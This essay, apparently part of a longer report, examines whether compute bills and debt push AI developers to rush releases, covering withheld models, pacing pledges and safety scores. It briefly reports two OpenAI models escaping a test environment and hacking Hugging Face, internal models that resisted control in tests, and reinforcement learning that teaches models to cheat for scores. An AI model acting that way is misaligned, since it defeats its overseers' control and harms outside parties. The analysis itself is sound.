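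Investors are a more direct source of pressure. When OpenAI announced the ads, Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked them to a broader effort to diversify revenue before a possible share sale. Huxiu reported that, in December, Friar said investors' second-biggest concern, after trust, was making money from ChatGPT's huge consumer audience. Those investors would care about unpaid use even if OpenAI had no long-term compute contracts.

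The timing fits the critics' account, since Altman called ads a last resort before OpenAI signed its largest deals, and the company introduced ads afterward. However, only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, roughly a tenth of its weekly users, and a company with that many free users would probably try advertising however much it owed. Anthropic has far firmer compute commitments than OpenAI, yet it has promised to keep ads out of Claude. The companies' different customer bases explain their choices better than the size of their bills does.

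## Models delayed or withheld despite the cost

If compute bills forced developers to release models too soon, developers would rarely hold back a model they could sell. Holding one back is good evidence against the claim only if the model was ready or nearly ready, waiting had a cost we can at least estimate, and the developer gave a safety reason at the time. The timing matters because a company can later describe an ordinary engineering delay as caution. OpenAI's shelved adult mode is a weak example because the company's investors expected little revenue from it.

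The revenue a developer gives up depends on how it holds a model back. A delay postpones all the revenue from the model. Restricted access still brings in money from a few chosen customers. A model that only the company's own staff can use earns nothing directly, though it may speed up their research.

| Model | Held back for | Who had access meanwhile | Revenue at stake | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
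| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | More than a year | A small group of partners | Probably small | Still restricted a year later |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | About three weeks | OpenAI and its testers | None directly | Two free models, August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months | About 50 organizations at first | Perhaps $0.8 billion | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, June 2026 |
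| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Up to 27 days | OpenAI staff and approved testers | Up to $1 billion | Release to customers, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Nobody, because training hadn't begun | Unknown | Training due to start in January 2027 |

### A copied voice and a free model

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, including an education company and a hospital system, because of the danger of fake voices in an election year. Voice cloning clearly had a market, since investors had valued ElevenLabs, a startup that sold it, at $1.1 billion two months earlier. But OpenAI was already selling preset voices made with the same technology, so it gave up only the riskiest use. It also decided this before it signed its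 largest compute deals.

In the summer of 2025, Altman twice postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. He attributed the first delay to an unexpected research advance, so only the second is relevant here. On July 11, days before the new launch date, he said OpenAI needed more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are public. OpenAI used the time partly to check how dangerous the model became when trained for harmful purposes. It released two versions on August 5.

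This delay meets two of the conditions, but the model was free, so OpenAI lost no direct sales by waiting. The Chinese developer Moonshot had also just released a strong open-weight model, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to organizations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

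Ordinary customers did not get Mythos Preview, which was a substantial advance. On Anthropic's capability index, it was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic did release, was only 1.0 point above that trend.

The model still brought in some money. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, gives its price as $125 per million output tokens, about three times the $40 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.2 in November. The high price also fits a less flattering explanation for the restriction, that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

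If that was the reason, withholding the model cost much less than it seems. Suppose Anthropic could have moved $500 million of compute from its older models to Mythos Preview and earned $2.50 per dollar of compute, or $1.25 billion in sales. If it was already earning $2.08 per dollar from other customers on the same chips, or $1.04 billion, the restriction cost only $210 million in lost sales.

I doubt that a chip shortage explains the whole decision. It would explain a high price or a waiting list, but not why Anthropic favored organizations that could fix important software. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June, it added safeguards that blocked high-risk hacking, which it would have had less reason to do if it had only been waiting for chips.

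Anthropic didn't suffer financially that spring. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and it raised $65 billion in May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted. It listed its shares in November. If a full release would have added 10% to revenue for two months, Anthropic gave up about $0.8 billion, or 1.2% of what it raised in May. The restriction may even have helped with investors by suggesting that Anthropic had something its rivals lacked.

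The case is therefore good evidence that a developer with large compute commitments can hold back its best model, but much weaker evidence that a developer could do so if it needed next month's sales to pay its suppliers.

### The hold on Astra

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI spends more cash than it takes in. On August 7, 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*). A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or attack such systems in new ways when given only a high-level goal.

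OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and delayed the wider release, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. Altman said the company was pushing hard to release the model and thought keeping the best models for a few people was a poor strategy, but needed a little more time (IT之家's *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026)). Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a report that the pause covered much of OpenAI's model development for two weeks that month.

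OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. The earlier estimate for a delay that costs OpenAI its normal growth was $37 million a day, so waiting would have cost about $1 billion. That is probably too high, since we don't know when Astra would have come out otherwise.

The delay is more impressive because OpenAI was about to ask investors for $30 billion, which gave it a reason to launch in August. But it wasn't short of cash, and it had just been embarrassed in July, when two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Another incident could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing a month's growth.

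### Publicity, politics and lawsuits

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than safety. A shortage of chips would weaken these cases as evidence, because a company that can't serve a model loses little by withholding it. Publicity, government pressure and fear of lawsuits cast doubt on a developer's principles, but a company that gives up revenue for any of these reasons has still waited despite its bills.

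Publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for it. Advertising is a better explanation for withholding Mythos Preview than for withholding Voice Engine, because Anthropic had a powerful product to sell two months later, while OpenAI went more than a year without releasing Voice Engine widely.

Government pressure is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's handling of Astra, which it tested with government agencies after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June mainly because of a government order. I don't count that shutdown as a voluntary delay, but it shows that Anthropic could stop selling a leading model without running out of money.

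Fear of liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful, especially with an open-weight model that it can't recall. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted approvingly that Amodei has argued that new AI laws shouldn't weaken existing liability or protect a company merely because it complies with them. Anthropic would have more reason to ask for legal protection if lawsuits were its only worry, but supporting a rule that also applies to rivals costs a company little compared with withholding a product.

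### The September pledges

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

Altman agreed the same day and promised similar access for evaluators, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He thought slowing down was worth the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

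The conditions made these pledges much less costly than they sounded. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, letting evaluators in, which doesn't require a company to give up any sales. The other steps depended on other companies or governments. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break competition law, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust rules.

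Anthropic told investors much the same in its S-1. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company said it would not limit the pace of frontier development alone. It also said that using AI to improve AI, which such limits are meant to restrain, was central to its business plan, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is reasonable as a claim about their relative positions, because customers can't switch to a better model if every developer waits. But a joint delay wouldn't reduce what the companies owe for compute. Even with no customers leaving for rivals, a three-month delay would cost OpenAI about $3.3 billion of revenue if it missed one quarter's growth. In the worst case estimated earlier, where all its growth runs a quarter late for a year, it would lose about $25 billion.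 So a developer with a rising compute bill can sincerely support pacing but be unable to afford much of it without new terms from its suppliers or more money from investors.

Critics also doubted the motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the call came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The leading company has something to gain if everybody slows down at once, but OpenAI supported the idea too, even though it was behind.

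The pledges unsettled some startup customers, and the pledges' effect on the companies' share sales was unclear at the time (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*). Startups may have worried because they had planned their next products around better models. Investors seem to have been less troubled, since two months later they paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company's published price range. However, they had also read that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

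Both companies went on releasing models that autumn. Progress had already accelerated before the pledges, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which studied how well OpenAI's models predict code they haven't seen. Since about February 2026, the error on that test has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Nobody had agreed on a limit, so this doesn't mean OpenAI broke its word, but it makes the lack of a limit more worrying.

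Outsiders will find it hard to check any future limit without better access to evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute. These could provide a useful test, because the share of compute that goes to building stronger models should fall if Anthropic slows down at a real cost to itself.

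### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November Anthropic went further than its September pledge. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could first improve its security and its models' alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented voluntary steps like this as a start toward the laws he wants, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

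Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic chose to delay training without an incident prompting it, and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's progress has accelerated as much as OpenAI's, its pretraining now improves about as much in six weeks as it did in ten months before 2026.

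But the delay doesn't meet the first condition, because Anthropic had no finished product to withhold. The delay may not reduce revenue this winter either, because Anthropic has more demand than it can meet and could use some of the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers. Any loss would come later, when the next model arrives late.

A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives this some support. It describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with much better pretraining results than earlier ones, so Anthropic had a strong new model to work on during the pause. We would need Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision to judge how much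 the pause cost.

Mowshowitz was also cautious about Amodei's claim to have given up revenue. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development and an international agreement. On that view, even a costly six-week delay is far too short.

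### A limit on how well models learn

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, one being that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and error.

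That gain can be large. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Under a limit on loss, developers would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train the next model.

Financial pressure would make this problem worse. If a developer needed a better product to pay its compute bill, but the limit kept it from pretraining a stronger model, it would look for improvements wherever the limit still allowed them. That could lead it to do more of the training in which models learn to cheat for higher scores.

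Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version of this limit, in which developers wouldn't train models with a lower loss for at least a few months. They judged that it would help but that other plans would work better, partly because developers could manipulate the measure. It could still be part of a broader agreement.

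### Models that stay inside the company

In November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) drew this account from more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

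Employees who knew the risks feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Their fears are useful evidence because the accident inquiries found that workers often notice pressure that managers deny. But these were fears about what executives would do, and none of the employees is reported to have said that a compute bill had forced a release.

OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the delay in pretraining. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

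Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company hadn't released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. We can't assume that Anthropic withheld all three for safety, because it may have built some only for research, or still been preparing some for sale. The November model was only a few weeks old, so it wasn't delayed if Anthropic was still testing it.

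Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave while the company uses it. The models that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster through customers' misuse and a 2% chance of causing one while it works for the developer. Withholding it lowers the total risk only from about 3% to 2%, but the developer loses all revenue from selling access and has to pay for the model's compute out of other income.

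Internal use can also increase the danger, because staff may give the model access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power, and fewer outsiders can see what it does. Parekh describes one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At the $40 price, the output would have sold for about $1,250, so a company can afford many such runs if they speed up its research.

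A developer may therefore gain from a model it never sells. If the model helps researchers build a better one sooner, the company recovers some of its spending when the better one launches. Mills also reported a proposal to keep the strongest models internal but sell products based on their work in fields such as science and mathematics. That would bring in revenue without giving customers direct access to the models, but it would also give the developer a commercial reason to run the dangerous model more often.

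After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. If this rule had applied to each of the three internal models, Anthropic would have spent 42 days between August and early December unable to use its newest model for that research. The rule slows the research somewhat but doesn't reduce immediate sales, and researchers can continue with the previous model while they wait.

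## Comparing developers with more and less debt

If heavy financial obligations make developers careless, the developers with the heaviest obligations should have the worst safety records. We can check this roughly for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek (a Chinese developer) and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX.

### Whose obligations are heaviest

Google can no longer quite pay for AI out of its profits, though it used to be the standard example of a developer that could. In the third quarter of 2026, its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in. This left it $9.1 billion short despite a profit of $26.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock that quarter.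 It also has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion.

But Alphabet is much larger. Its revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter (Li, 2026, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*), so its commitments equal about two years of revenue. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, or four years counting only its cloud minimums.

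SpaceX relies more on ordinary borrowing. Pau and Weinberg reported in The Information that its debt rose from $14 billion at the end of 2024 to about $23 billion a year later, and that $4.5 billion of that came from a lease on equipment for xAI. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, SpaceX owed $29.1 billion by March 2026, which was about 18 months of revenue. It has since borrowed far more to buy Nvidia chips, in a deal that closed at $44 billion in November (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*).

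In October, when SpaceX put the borrowing at $40 billion, the most expensive part carried an interest rate of up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive of its first bonds (Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*). Even if the rate were 8.75% on all $44 billion, the interest would be $3.9 billion a year. That is about 13% of SpaceX's annual AI revenue if every quarter matched the third, when it reached $7.6 billion (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

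The table puts these obligations beside each company's latest safety score, which runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Debt | Compute commitments or plans | Years of revenue | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly notes that Amazon can turn into shares | $900.9 billion | 13 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Unknown | $750 billion, largely plans | 15 if all of it were binding | 2.28 |
| Google | $28.7 billion of new notes in one quarter | $1.08 trillion, for all of Alphabet | 2 | 2.01 |
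| Meta | About $59 billion at the end of 2025 | No comparable total | Unknown | 1.32 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | $29.1 billion in March 2026, before the chip deal | No comparable total | Unknown | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0.47 |

Which developer carries the heaviest financial burden depends on the measure. Anthropic has the most signed commitments for its size, SpaceX has the most conventional debt for its size among the companies with usable figures, and OpenAI has the greatest need for new money. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the safety scores could make almost any theory look right.

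### What the safety scores measure

The scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, harm already done and protection for whistleblowers.

xAI's low score fits the critics' claim, but Anthropic's doesn't, since it has the highest score and enormous fixed bills. The grades for risk assessment, the area closest to pre-release testing, are even less helpful to critics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all got a C+, although one has more cash than it needs for now, one burns $45 billion a year and one has a hugely profitable advertising business.

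These scores are a rough guide to conduct. The institute can't check most of what companies claim, and because it relies mainly on their disclosures, a secretive company can look the same as a careless one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered its survey, while xAI and DeepSeek did not. Each expert also decided how to weigh the evidence.

The panel graded companies rather than launches, and we can learn little from a company's whistleblower policy about whether a bill led it to shorten a test. The evidence also stops on June 3, 2026, before SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public and before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

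### Google and Meta had plenty of cash

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its version of a system card, until about three weeks later. Alphabet had roughly $95 billion of cash and securities at the time, so it didn't urgently need the model's revenue. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If it had, only the report was late, but users had to trust Google's claim until the card came out.

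A worse case involved Meta, which had more cash than debt. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Longer testing wouldn't have caught this problem, because the chatbots would have been following the rules. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it benefits when people spend more time with its products.

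The institute's reviewers also mentioned a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so it takes in that much in around 16 hours. A penalty this small gives even a rich company little financial reason to be careful.

Developers can evidently behave badly without being short of money. This doesn't rule out financial pressure as a cause in other cases, just as lung cancer in nonsmokers doesn't show that smoking is safe.

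### xAI borrowed and DeepSeek didn't need to

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. It was borrowing heavily and losing money. SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. Of the six developers, xAI looks most like the company critics have in mind.

But xAI had raised $5 billion in debt and another $5 billion by selling shares about a week before the launch, so it could have afforded to wait a month for the system card. It may still have wanted a success to show investors before the next funding round, as the indebted oil companies did when they completed wells early.

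Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photos of real people, including minors, into sexualized images. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Charging for a dangerous feature looks like putting revenue first, though it also makes abusers easier to identify. xAI announced a $20 billion share sale during the scandal, so it wasn't about to run out of money then either.

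xAI came fourth in the institute's previous index, as Fortune (2025) reported, and seventh in the new one. During those months it joined SpaceX, whose satellite internet business had made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. So its rank fell while its financial backing arguably improved. We shouldn't read too much into the fall, because the institute had also added an indicator for major safety incidents, and xAI had stopped answering the survey.

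Renting chips to rivals has also made SpaceX less dependent on Grok. Market strategist Cory Johnson told Michigan Public, in *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), that SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok hadn't impressed customers. At the original price of $15 billion a year (The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*), Anthropic's rent equals about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter.

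Much of the new chip debt probably supports the same rental business, which MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) describes as growing rapidly. If tenants' rent covers the interest, SpaceX can repay its lenders whenever it releases the next version of Grok.

DeepSeek scored even lower than xAI. High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, paid for its early models, so DeepSeek had no known outside investors to satisfy when it released R1 in January 2025. It hasn't published a safety framework, and the institute's reviewers thought its rating largely reflected China's regulatory environment. Pressure from a lender is unlikely to explain the low score, but DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

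### Other reasons to hurry

Each rival explanation predicts that a different event should change how carefully a developer tests:

| Cause of the haste | Event that should change testing |
|---|---|
| Compute bills | A large payment comes due, or a contract ends |
| Competition for users | A rival launches a better model |
| The race for more capable systems | A rival gets ahead in research, even without a launch |
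| The founder's beliefs | The founder leaves or has a change of heart |
| Weak regulation | A law with real penalties takes effect |

**Competition for users** could explain why companies with such different finances have made similar changes to their safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. Even without debt, any of the four could worry about losing customers to a company that didn't pause.

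**The race to build more capable systems** overlaps with competition for users but affects different decisions. A company has to launch its model to win customers, but if it mainly wants to automate its own research, it can start using the model privately first. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished some of their work only after the model had been used broadly inside the company for a period. That fits a race for capability, since a launch deadline alone gives OpenAI no reason to use the model internally before the tests are done.

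**Founders' beliefs** may affect both borrowing and safety, which makes them especially hard to separate from the effect of debt. Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX. About 302 million of his restricted shares, worth $41 billion at the IPO price, vest only if the company reaches certain market values and builds data centers in space that can supply 100 terawatts of computing a year. A founder that ambitious might borrow a lot and also have little patience for safety paperwork, and forgiving the debt wouldn't make him more patient. Anthropic's founders have signed huge contracts too, but they started the company partly because they worried about AI's dangers.

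Max Tegmark, the institute's president, mainly blames **weak regulation**. That might explain why no company scored above a C+, but it is less useful for explaining the gap between Anthropic and xAI, since both operate in the United States under much the same rules. The French developer Mistral came last of all nine companies, although the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI laws. Regulators had barely begun to enforce those laws by June, so Mistral's score doesn't prove that the laws fail.

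### When the race causes the commitments

A developer has to order data centers and chips years before it can use them. Suppose its leaders expect rivals to build much better models by 2028, so they commit to enough compute to keep up and also tell staff to launch sooner. A comparison with a slower developer would show larger bills and shorter tests, even if the bills had no effect on the tests.

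Suppose three developers that race hard each owe ten years of revenue and test each model for 20 days, while three that don't race each owe two years of revenue and test for 40 days. Debt would appear to cause the 20-day difference. But if racing explains all of it, cutting what the first three owe by 80% would leave their tests at 20 days.

The bias can also run the other way. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some of them probably choose it because they think its models are safer. Their demand gives it a reason to buy more compute, so a good safety record could lead to large commitments. This would hide some of the harm that commitments do.

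Competition can lead developers to take on financial commitments that later prolong the rush to release. Developers still have to pay for those contracts after competition eases. If every developer wanted to slow down in 2028, the ones with large payments due that year would find it hardest.

### Why six companies aren't enough

Suppose we could agree on a ranking of the six developers from lightest to heaviest obligations. If the claim were true, the same ranking should run from safest to least safe. Six companies can be ordered in 720 ways, and chance alone would produce an order within two swaps between neighbors of the predicted one about 3% of the time. A much looser match could easily be luck.

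The actual order is far from the one the claim predicts. If Anthropic has the heaviest obligations, the claim predicts that it would rank last on safety, but it ranks first. Even if the other five companies matched the prediction perfectly, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship, would be only 0.14. If we instead rank the companies by how badly they need outside money, Anthropic moves toward the low end and the claim looks better. We can't tell from six data points which ranking is right, and the companies also differ in size, country, products and leadership.

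### Better tests

Following the same developer over time is a stronger approach, because its founder and country usually stay the same while its finances change. Researchers would need to know how many days testers had with each model, what problems they found, and which ones the developer fixed before launch.

Researchers could start by comparing how developers behave before and after signing a large contract. Suppose a developer's average testing time falls from 30 days to 22 after it signs, while at developers that signed nothing it falls from 30 to 25. The developers without a contract also cut five days, so the contract could account for at most three of the eight days cut by the developer that signed. Whatever led that developer to sign might have caused the three-day reduction instead.

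Researchers can learn more from the date when payments begin than from the date when a lease is signed. Many of Anthropic's leases start only when a supplier hands over a finished data center, so a late power connection can postpone the bill for reasons unrelated to the next model. Researchers would have to account for the missing chips, which could also slow the model down.

**Funding deadlines** offer another test. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027. If investors' expectations shorten testing, OpenAI's launches should cluster before the sale and follow shorter testing than later launches do. Researchers should record that prediction now and use the first sale date OpenAI announces, since the company might move the sale to suit a delayed model.

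A cash windfall should ease financial pressure to release early. SpaceX had $15.9 billion of cash in March 2026 and about $100 billion of cash and securities after its IPO, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). If xAI skimped on safety because it was short of money, Grok's next releases should come with longer tests and more complete system cards. If the reason was Musk's beliefs or competition, the money should make little difference.

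An IPO is an imperfect test of the effect of extra cash because it also brings quarterly reports and impatient shareholders. SpaceX told investors it would spend some of the money on more AI computing, which creates new bills. Extra cash without new shareholders would be a better test, like the tax break that Cohn and Wardlaw used in their study of workplace injuries. An unexpected jump in the rent SpaceX gets for its existing chips would come close.

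Any of these tests would need many launches. If testing times typically vary by about 10 days and financial pressure shortens them by five, researchers would need about 63 launches under pressure and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Six developers that each released a major model every two months would take three and a half years to produce those 126 launches. Researchers could detect a 10-day effect in less than a year, but only if the developers published their testing dates.
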